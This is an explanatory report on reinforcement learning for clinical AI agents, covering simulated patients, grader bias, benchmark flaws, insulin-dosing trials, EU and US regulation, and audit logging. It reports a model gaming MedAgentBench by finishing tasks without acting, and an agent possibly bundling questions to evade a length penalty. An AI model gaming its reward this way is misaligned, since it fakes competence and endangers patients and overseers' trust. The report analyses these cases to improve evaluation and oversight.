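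Better evidence comes from board-certified clinicians, who compared the trained and untrained agents on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of cases and the untrained one in 10.3%. The biggest difference was in how completely the agents gathered information. On the safety of the treatment plan, the clinicians most often rated the two agents equal. The patients were still simulated, and the clinicians compared two versions of a language model, so their preference doesn't show that either is as good as a doctor.

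### When the patient and the grader share a model's errors

In ResidencyRL, Gemini models play the agent and the patient, write and check the cases, and grade the results. If these models all wrongly treated a drug as safe in pregnancy, a case could list it as the right treatment for a pregnant patient, the check would pass, and the agent would earn full marks for prescribing it. The symptom patterns come from an outside dataset, which offers some protection against shared errors, but not against errors about treatment.

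In the 97 comparisons, the grader was biased towards the trained agent. Where clinicians preferred the trained agent, the grader typically scored it 0.61 points higher than the untrained one on a five-point scale. In the 12 cases where they did not, the grader still typically scored it 0.31 points higher. A developer relying on the grader alone would have counted at least half of those 12 as improvements. Liévin and colleagues attribute the bias to training the agent on similar automated scores.

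Clinicians judged 99 of 100 encounters realistic, but an agent can still learn a bad habit from a conversation that seems realistic. When the agent asks several questions at once, the simulated patient is supposed to answer only the first. In the published example, she answers two together more than once. The agent loses reward for long conversations, so with such a patient it can gain by bundling its questions to save turns. Oncologists who reviewed other cases named bundled questions as a recurring fault, because they could overwhelm someone with a possible cancer diagnosis. The paper doesn't test whether the length penalty caused the bundling.

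Making simulated patients more lifelike can make them less accurate. *Baichuan-M2* reports that patients played by the model DeepSeek-V3 strayed further from their medical records and disclosed more irrelevant private information when given psychological traits. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) cites an experiment showing that the choice of simulator can also change an agent's score substantially. Developers could therefore repeat their tests with patient and grader models from different companies, although models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

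Testing with human actors is a stronger check than testing with simulated patients. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), actors played the patients in 120 text consultations, half with a simulation-trained agent and half with the model it started from. Independent raters scored the trained agent higher in 46 of 60 matched pairs. This suggests that the agent's skills did not depend entirely on the quirks of a simulated patient. But the actors followed written scenarios and revealed key facts only when they judged that the agent had earned them, so real patients could behave differently.

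### An environment that rewarded doing nothing

MedAgentBench tests whether an AI agent can do routine tasks in a simulated hospital record system. For example, the agent may have to look up a patient's potassium level and order replacement potassium if the level is below 3.5. A program checks the result, which seems safer than having a language model grade it.

Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, tested an agent that ended every task immediately without looking anything up. It passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks, a figure they call the silent-finish ceiling. Many of the patients needed no treatment, so doing nothing was correct, and the checker did not test whether the agent had established this. In four types of task, 70% to 97% of the cases needed no action.

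Within 200 steps of reinforcement learning, a small language model was taking the shortcut and passed none of the tasks that required it to act. Someone who saw only its total score might have thought it had learned some medicine.

The audit also found that some checkers rejected clinically correct orders because they required a format that was not in the instructions. Another checker misclassified 4 of its 30 cases because it used the current date to decide whether a follow-up scan was due, although the records were from 2023.

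The corrected version removes many of the tasks that needed no action and fixes the date. It has 508 tasks, and an agent that does nothing passes 8.9% of them. A new reward gives 1 point for a correct result and up to 0.25 for a partly correct order. It subtracts 0.15 for a needless order and 0.20 for finishing without looking anything up. A missed order and a needless order each score between 1.10 and 1.25 points lower than the right decision. A clinician might accept such similar penalties for a flu vaccine but not for potassium, which can stop the heart if a patient gets too much.

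The new version also has only 45 tasks that test restraint by requiring no action, compared with 463 that require action. Mantravadi and colleagues therefore report results for the two kinds separately. GPT-5.5, for instance, passed 77.3% of the tasks that required action and 93.3% of those that did not.

Fixing the environment did not make reinforcement learning work well. The small model passed 16.6% of test tasks before training, 18.2% after reinforcement learning and 34.1% after supervised training on worked examples. In ten of the 19 task types tested, the untrained model never succeeded. The algorithm learns nothing from a task when every attempt earns the same reward. Some tasks also required an exact medical code, which the model could not find by guessing because every wrong code earned the same penalty.

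Before any training, developers could run an agent that does nothing, which takes minutes to build, and one that always acts. Jeter and colleagues based their objection about a no-drug policy for sepsis on the same kind of check.

### Cases written by someone who knew the answer

Developers often build simulated cases from hospital records, and those records can reveal the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues tested four language models on 1,053 emergency admissions, asking them to choose the diagnosis from 50 groups. The models were right 25.4% of the time when they read the patient's arrival notes and earlier medical history. Accuracy rose to 39.7% with a benchmark-style summary that a language model had written from the hospital notes, and to 45.3% with the history section of the discharge summary.

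Deleting the names of diagnoses did not shrink the gap. Hindsight may also have affected which symptoms the doctors mentioned. Some of the extra detail was probably available when the patient arrived, but the database has no doctor's notes from then, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

A system rewarded on such cases could learn to recognise telltale words instead of which questions to ask. The ranking of six agents barely changed between the two kinds of text, so the benchmark may still show which of two systems is better, even if it exaggerates how good both are.

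Zhu and colleagues found that the laboratory results simulators invented contained too little information. Results from general-purpose language models kept only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal in real results, compared with 70% to 84% for models trained on hospital records. An agent trained on the weaker results might learn that blood tests are less useful than they are. Benchmark designers had worried more that simulators given the diagnosis would invent test results to match it, but the study found that giving them the diagnosis made almost no difference.

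### Silent trials

A silent trial runs the system on live data from real patients before anyone knows their outcomes, so it doesn't rely on simulated patients or hindsight. It can show, for example, that a laboratory result usually arrives two hours too late for the system to use. Developers can also run several policies at once, each trained with different reward weights, and ask clinicians to review the patients for whom the policies recommend different actions. This extends the sensitivity test to current patients.

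The treating clinicians see no advice, so their decisions are useful feedback for the same reason as the radiologists' first readings.

However, patients in a silent trial still receive the clinicians' treatment. If the system would have given more fluid, the trial can't show what the fluid would have done or what the system would have recommended next. Zhao points out that a new policy can also lead patients into conditions that rarely occur in the records, where its recommendations may be unreliable. A silent trial can't test for this because the system's recommendations don't affect treatment.

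Detecting rare errors also requires many test cases. If reviewers find no dangerous recommendations in 300 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At a hospital that makes 100 such decisions a day, that rate would mean an average of one dangerous recommendation a day.

### Insulin doses under a doctor's supervision

At some point clinicians have to see the advice and act on it. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the few reinforcement learning treatment policies to have reached this stage. The system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It learned from the records of 12,981 patients by trying doses on a model of how their blood glucose responds, and also learned to stay close to doctors' own doses.

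The reward after each measurement depends on glucose. The published formula seems to have a misplaced bracket, because as written it gives every realistic reading the lowest score, −1. With the bracket moved, the reward is 1 at about 6.2 mmol/L and falls to 0 at both ends of the target range, 3.9 and 10.0. It drops immediately to −1 below 3.9 and reaches −1 at about 12 above the range. A reading of 2.0, which can be life-threatening, therefore scores the same as 3.8 or 13. Few clinicians would treat these as equally bad, so it matters that a doctor checked the doses.

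In a test on 40 past patients, the system's doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. At another hospital, experts who did not know each plan's source preferred the system's to the treating doctor's in 64.2% of comparisons. Endocrinologists then reviewed 40 of the system's plans at the bedside, which was not a silent trial because they could see the recommendations.

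The final stage was a 2022 trial at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai with 16 patients, for up to five days each. The system showed its doses in the hospital's ordering software. The doctor in charge confirmed them twice a day and could reject any. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the doses.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose from finger-prick tests | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
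| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had a severe episode of low glucose. But the trial had no comparison group, and patients in hospital usually improve when doctors adjust their insulin. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues assumed that doctors alone would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the same fall they then observed with the system. The trial shows that the system could work safely under close supervision for a few days, but not that it was better than a doctor. Doctors rejected about one in ten recommendations, and these would be the most useful evidence about faults in the reward.

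*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a randomised trial of a similar tool, did include a comparison group and found the tool no worse than endocrinologists, within a margin set in advance. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of such trials, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the tool and 73.6% with senior endocrinologists (95% interval for the difference, −2.7 to 8.0 points). It is not clear whether the tool learned its policy by reinforcement learning.

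### Regulatory sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer and a national authority agree on a plan to develop or test a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority gives guidance, can stop the testing if serious risks appear, and writes a report at the end. A developer who follows the plan and the guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for harm to others. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave each member state until August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would add a sandbox at EU level and postpone some of the Act's other deadlines.

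Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock for AI products that count as medical devices. It began with a small pilot in 2024, and the MHRA chose seven technologies for a second phase in 2025. The MHRA is using it to work out what evidence a regulator should require from products that fit poorly into existing rules, and taking part does not bring approval.

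A sandbox lets someone outside the company ask who chose the reward's weights and what happens when those weights change, but it helps only if the test plan includes those questions. If the plan measures agreement with past treatment, a policy that copies unequal care could pass.

### Would a new reward fit an approved plan?

Medical software usually changes after approval, and in the US a significant change normally requires another FDA review. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get specified changes approved in advance. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should describe each change, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Updates can be manual or automatic, but the device must keep its intended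 use.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that continue learning. Substantial modifications require a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

Retraining on new patients with the same reward should fit such a plan fairly easily, but changing the reward is harder because the old one may be part of the test. If the designers in the organ-support example raise the weight from 0.3 to 0.4, the new version recommends B instead of A. It then scores lower than the old version under the old reward and fails the test, although it does what they intended. Testing with the new reward would almost always favor the new version. The plan would therefore need separate limits for survival and for days of support, set before retraining. Even then, a regulator could reasonably treat a different trade-off between the two as a new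 claim about the device's benefits.

Continued learning from overrides is harder still, because nobody can describe in advance what clinicians will reject. Fear of lawsuits, for instance, can change their responses even when the patients have not changed. A workable plan would probably keep a fixed set of cases with confirmed diagnoses out of training, limit how far recommendations can move in one update, and restore the previous version if an update fails. It should also compare each version with the one the regulator first approved. If the plan compares each update only with the one before and allows a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, ten updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule.

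## Audit trails: what is recorded and what it can show

To compare a new version of a system with the one it first approved, a regulator needs records of both. Someone investigating a harmful recommendation also needs to know why the designers chose the reward, which clinicians' judgements were used in training, and what the system did for the patient. Different people usually hold this information, often in different organisations.

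### Why the designers chose the reward

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a six-part document that designers write before launch and keep updating afterwards. The last column of the table shows what designers might write for the earlier organ-support reward, where w is the number of points subtracted for each day of support.

| Part | What it covers | Invented example |
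|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | One intensive care unit, from January |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known ways of gaming the reward | Rewards survival and fewer days of support; an early death wrongly counts as a small benefit |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can contest a decision | Families can ask a second doctor to review a recommendation |
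| Implementation | How the designers built the reward, scaled its terms and collected data | w = 0.3, from a survey of 12 doctors |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch | Results at six values of w |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what triggers an early review, and a changelog | Every six months, or if doctors reject a fifth of recommendations |

Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between their documentation and other AI documentation, which usually describes a model at one moment. If the designers raised w from 0.3 to 0.4, the code would show only the new number. The changelog would give the date and the reason, and could note that the system now recommends treatment B instead of A.

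The paper's worked examples are a chatbot, a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control. A medical version would also need to record, for example, who set the trade-off between survival and days on machines, and whether patients had a say. The examples show how to fill in a report, but they don't test whether filling one in prevents mistakes. Designers write the reports themselves, so they can find a respectable reason for a weight after seeing its results. Requiring them to write the changelog entry before testing the new version would make this harder.

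### What the system did

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe MedLog, a protocol for recording each use of a medical AI system. Hospitals already log who opens a patient's electronic record, but those logs don't capture what an AI model received or produced. MedLog creates one record each time a model runs, with nine fields:

1. **Header:** the time, a unique event number and the version of MedLog.
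2. **Model:** which model ran, and which version.
3. **User:** the person or program that called the model.
4. **Target:** the patient or insurance claim that the output concerns.
5. **Inputs:** the data or prompt, or a pointer to where the hospital stores it.
6. **Internal artifacts:** optional details such as confidence estimates, retrieved documents or the model's written reasoning.
7. **Outputs:** what the clinician or patient saw.
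8. **Outcomes:** what the clinician did and how the patient fared, if known.
9. **Feedback:** ratings or comments from users.

A first message stores the record's first five fields when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then fails. Later messages with the same event number add the output and, perhaps weeks afterwards, the outcome. A shared run number links the steps of a longer task, such as searching guidelines, drafting a plan and checking it.

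Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital would produce gigabytes to terabytes of audit records a day. To save space, it can store pointers instead of copies. It can also keep full details during a pilot and after major updates, then keep them only for random samples and high-risk cases. It can keep summaries longer than the detailed records.

The researchers tested MedLog in four places.

| Place | What the AI system does | Days | Patients | Records |
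|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warns of worsening tetanus, using a pulse sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Reads patients' notes for a report on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The pilots show what a record of use can reveal, but not whether an investigator could trace bad advice back to a reward, because none of these systems recommends treatment.

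Clinicians in Bern had noticed that the warning system, BEACON, often raised alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. At one prediction every five minutes, the records cover about 88 hours per patient, so the first hour was only about 1% of the monitored time. The share of alarms in that hour was similar in patients who later developed organ failure (16.4%) and those who stayed stable (17.4%), so these alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. The hospital stopped notifying physicians of alerts from the first hour.

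Part of the clustering probably came from BEACON's alarm rule, which silences further alarms after each one and extends the silence for patients who stay at high risk. The paper doesn't report how patients fared after the change, so it is unclear whether the hospital also lost some useful warnings.

The log also showed a fault that nobody at the bedside had reported. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. BEACON had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients who don't worry them. A falling score could therefore reassure staff when it meant only that nobody had taken blood recently. Earlier testing on past records had found only a small effect, but that testing had excluded the times when key measurements were missing.

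Alarms may also have changed the data that BEACON relied on. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. The doctors and the system may both have been responding to the same decline in a patient's condition. But if alarms do prompt tests, a system retrained on these records would partly be learning from the effects of its own alarms. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to document such effects of a system on the setting where it works.

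The tetanus pilot is the most relevant to expert feedback. For one patient, a study doctor confirmed eight alerts as they came in. The doctor dismissed or was unsure about five others, but the patient's recorded condition worsened within six hours of each. If a developer had used the doctor's responses as training labels, those five responses would have counted against alerts that may have been right. However, the data cover only one patient, and another 24 alerts came more than six hours from the change, so some of the five may have matched it by chance.

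In San Diego, a language model answered each question about a patient several times. Its answers matched 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. The hospital can use these rates to decide which answers to check first, although answers that match can still be wrong.

### The judgements in between

A Reward Report describes in general terms how designers collect and filter their data, and a MedLog record begins when the finished model runs. Neither records how a single clinician's judgement was used in training. MedLog's model field can identify the version of the training data, so a separate record of individual judgements could be linked to a MedLog record through that version.

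The following audit trail is invented. A developer trained a hospital system on clinicians' comparisons to recommend treatments for common conditions. The case concerns gout, a painful inflammation of the joints. Doctors can treat it with ibuprofen, which can damage weak kidneys, or with prednisolone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case version | Case 212, version 1: a 68-year-old with gout, no information about kidneys |
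| Rater's role | Rater 17, rheumatologist |
| Judgement and reason | Prefers ibuprofen: "Works as well and won't raise blood sugar" |
| Dissent | Rater 31, pharmacist, prefers prednisolone: "Kidney function unknown" |
| Rubric version | Rating guide 3, which has no option for missing information |
| Reward-model version | 8, trained on case 212, version 2, which adds severe kidney disease |
| Policy version | 12, trained with reward model 8 |
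| Output | Recommends ibuprofen for a patient with gout and severe kidney disease |
| Override | None: the doctor accepted the recommendation |
| Outcome | Acute kidney injury three days later |

An investigator could work backwards from the injury:

1. Check the inputs. The system had received the patient's kidney results, so missing data does not explain the advice.
2. Run the previous policy on the same inputs. Version 11 recommends prednisolone, so the fault arrived with version 12.
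3. Compare the reward models. Version 7 scored prednisolone 1.2 points higher, which in the Bradley–Terry model means that 77% of clinicians would prefer it. Version 8 scores ibuprofen 0.8 points higher.
4. List the judgements that were new in version 8. Forty of them concern cases whose text changed after the clinicians had rated them.
5. Retrain the reward model without those 40. Prednisolone leads again, by 1.1 points.

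The cause was a clerical error: after the pharmacist objected, someone added severe kidney disease to the case but kept the old votes. If the trail didn't record which version of the case each vote was for, it would seem to show a rheumatologist recommending ibuprofen to a patient with severe kidney disease. The pharmacist's objection is also worth recording because it explains why the case changed.

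A real investigation would usually be harder than this example. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons at once, and training involves some randomness, so the investigator would have to repeat step 5 several times to be sure that the 40 judgements made the difference. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to compare, so the investigator would have to retrain the policy itself. Both methods require the developer to keep old models and data, which costs more than keeping a log.

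### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with records of use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The purposes of these logs, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, include identifying risks and substantial modifications and helping the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, monitor it after sale. Article 19, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. These articles don't list specific fields for medical systems, so a log could comply without recording overrides or outcomes, which MedLog records.

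Other parts of the Act are more relevant to the reward. Article 11 requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV must explain what the system is designed to optimise for, where the training data came from and how people labelled it. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years. A description of the labelling procedure would satisfy the labelling requirement without any record of what each rater chose or why raters disagreed.

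The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date generally applies to a medical AI system if the device rules require an independent body to assess it, as they currently do for most software that informs treatment.

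Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer who launches in July 2028 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years. Replacing the reward might count as a significant change, which would give the developer a reason to keep a flawed reward.

The logging rules for devices may also change before they take effect. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited. These limits can apply to Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a hospital might have to keep logs from a device whose maker had a reduced duty to build in logging.

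A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 went further and would move medical devices to a different section of the Act's list of regulated products. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that AI devices would stay within the scope of the Act but lose its high-risk requirements, unless the Commission added some through later acts. Articles 12, 19 and 26 would then no longer apply to them directly. The July 2026 regulation made the same move for machinery, but it obliges the Commission to write matching requirements, including log-keeping, into the machinery rules. For medical devices, the proposal would let the Commission decide whether to do so.

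Parliament and the Council decide on the proposal jointly, according to a European Parliament summary (2025). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. A hospital buying a dosing system in early December 2026 therefore can't know whether the AI Act's logging duties will ever cover the system. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, has criticised the position of Parliament's health committee and warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients.

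### What American law requires

In the US, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and their contractors to have audit controls, which are mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient information. They must also review these records regularly. The rule is meant to protect this information, so a hospital could comply by logging who opened a chart and when, without recording what an AI system recommended.

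The FDA's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, require secure, time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted an entry, without hiding the earlier version. Case 212 needed this protection. But Part 11 covers ratings used to train a model only if other FDA rules require those records or a company submits them to the agency. The FDA's quality rules also require manufacturers to document design decisions and changes. A reward weight is arguably a design decision, but a single clinician's vote is harder to classify as one.

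| Rules | Record of use | Record of training judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | None |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 and Annex IV | None | Origin of the data and labelling procedure |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity in systems with patient information | Activity in the rating system, if it holds such information |
| FDA Part 11 | Changes to records that FDA rules require | The same, if FDA rules require the ratings |
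| FDA quality rules | Complaints and investigations | Design decisions and changes |

A developer could follow all of these and still be unable to complete step 4 of the gout investigation. Hospitals could address this in their contracts by requiring the developer to keep individual judgements and old model versions for as long as the hospital keeps its logs. Six months would often be too short, because a missed cancer may take years to be discovered.

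### From what happened to why

A log can show when a problem began without showing why. Noori and colleagues describe a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation that uses a model to predict hospital admissions. In mid-2023 its monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test. Staff investigated and found that the laboratory had switched to a new test kit in March. They could not have told from the data alone whether the shift came from a new kit or a change in patients' health. The effect on patients' risk scores was small.

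The reasons people and models give are not fully reliable either. A rater may choose by instinct and then write a quick justification. MedLog can store a language model's written reasoning, but that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, especially if training rewarded only the final decisions, as in the infertility study.

Confounding also makes logged outcomes hard to interpret. For example, when kidney damage follows a dose of ibuprofen, an infection may have caused it. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong the evidence is for each link between a recommendation and an outcome.

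### Records that nobody reads, or that nobody made

The Bern pilot produced almost 2,000 records a day from one part of one hospital. Reading a day's records at ten seconds each would take about five and a half hours. In practice, a program has to select which records people review, and it can select poorly. In Bern, a program tracked the difference in BEACON's accuracy between men and women, and its score briefly crossed the warning threshold, reaching 0.231 against a limit of 0.225. The researchers attributed this mainly to small numbers of patients. The program had also estimated normal variation from only two 18-day periods, far too few to set a dependable limit.

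In the gout example, suppose doctors had rejected the same ibuprofen recommendation for four other patients in the previous month, each time citing kidney disease. The log would have contained evidence of the problem, but it would have helped only if someone had the job of reviewing repeated overrides and the authority to suspend the system.

Sampling records can obscure an error that affects a small group. In New York, the model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up 2,122 of the 2.9 million records. A random sample of 1% would have kept about 21 of them, enough to suspect an error but too few to measure it well.

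If a system records only the cases it rates as high-risk, its log leaves out those it wrongly rated as low-risk. The tetanus system created a record only when its predicted probability passed 50%, so reviewers could use its log to find false alarms but not missed cases. A hospital's log will also omit any use of a chatbot on a doctor's personal phone.

When managers judge a system by its log, staff and developers have a reason to make the log look better instead of improving care. Noori and colleagues warn that developers could reduce recorded harms by narrowing the definition of what to log. This would be reward hacking by people, and the researchers recommend committing to an analysis plan in advance.

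### Protecting patients and raters

A log that links a patient's data, the system's advice and the outcome is as sensitive as a medical record. Many pairs of inputs and outputs, especially with confidence estimates, can also help an attacker work out whose records trained the model. Noori and colleagues recommend encryption, pseudonyms, role-based access and a record of who has opened the log. For example, a quality team might see patterns of overrides without names, while an investigator could open one patient's full trail for a stated reason.

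They also suggest storing only pointers to the medical record, which could keep MedLog outside the set of records that HIPAA gives patients a right to see. This limits exposure, but it could also make it harder for an injured patient to obtain the log. Elsewhere in the paper, they hope that patients will be able to download their AI records, and a hospital would have to provide for that deliberately.

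Raters need protection too. Removing names may not be enough, because a specialty, a hospital and a date can identify the only kidney specialist on duty. A rater who expects a lawyer to read each judgement may also choose the answer that is easiest to defend.

Like the radiologists' fear of lawsuits, clinicians answering out of caution would distort the reward without leaving any sign in the log. If 60 of 100 clinicians think a mild symptom can wait until morning, only 11 of those 60 need to choose hospital out of caution for the reward model to favour sending these patients there.

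It is uncertain how much more defensively raters judge when their names are recorded. A developer could measure this by randomly telling some raters that their names will stay with their judgements and others that only a code will, then comparing their choices. A reasonable compromise is to store codes in the training record and have a separate custodian keep the list of names, opening it only under agreed conditions. Investigators would still know each rater's role and could see whether one person's judgements caused a fault. Managers could not routinely use the records to rank clinicians, so raters would have less reason to be defensive.

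### Making changes detectable

After an injury, a developer or hospital might want to alter the log. One safeguard is a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. Each new fingerprint also includes the one before it:

Fₙ = H(Fₙ₋₁, H(recordₙ))

Here H is the hash function and Fₙ is the fingerprint after record n. If someone changes record 50, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

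A person who controls the whole log could change an entry and then recalculate every fingerprint. To guard against this, the hospital can send the latest fingerprint, which doesn't reveal patients' data, to an outside body such as a regulator every hour. Rewriting older entries would then produce a chain that doesn't match the outside copy, so only changes to the last hour's entries could go undetected.

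The method also lets the hospital erase a record when its retention period ends. The hospital keeps only the record's fingerprint, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. Each record should include a random number, which the hospital erases with the rest of the record. Otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record, such as a yes-or-no vote, and test the guess against the fingerprint.

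None of this helps if the original entry was false or nobody made one. The AI system should therefore not control its own log. MedLog sends messages through a write-only connection, so a system can add entries but not read them back. The hospital should also store the log on separate machines, under an account that neither the AI system nor its developer can use to change or delete anything.

A system that reports on itself can still send a wrong or incomplete message. Noori and colleagues suggest placing the recorder at the gateway between the hospital's software and the model, where it can copy each request and answer, so that the log doesn't depend on the model's own reports. The clinicians' training judgements also need an independent record. If the rating software had saved each vote, with the exact text the clinician had read, to a store that the training team couldn't edit, an automatic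 check could have found the mismatch in case 212 before anyone trained reward model 8.
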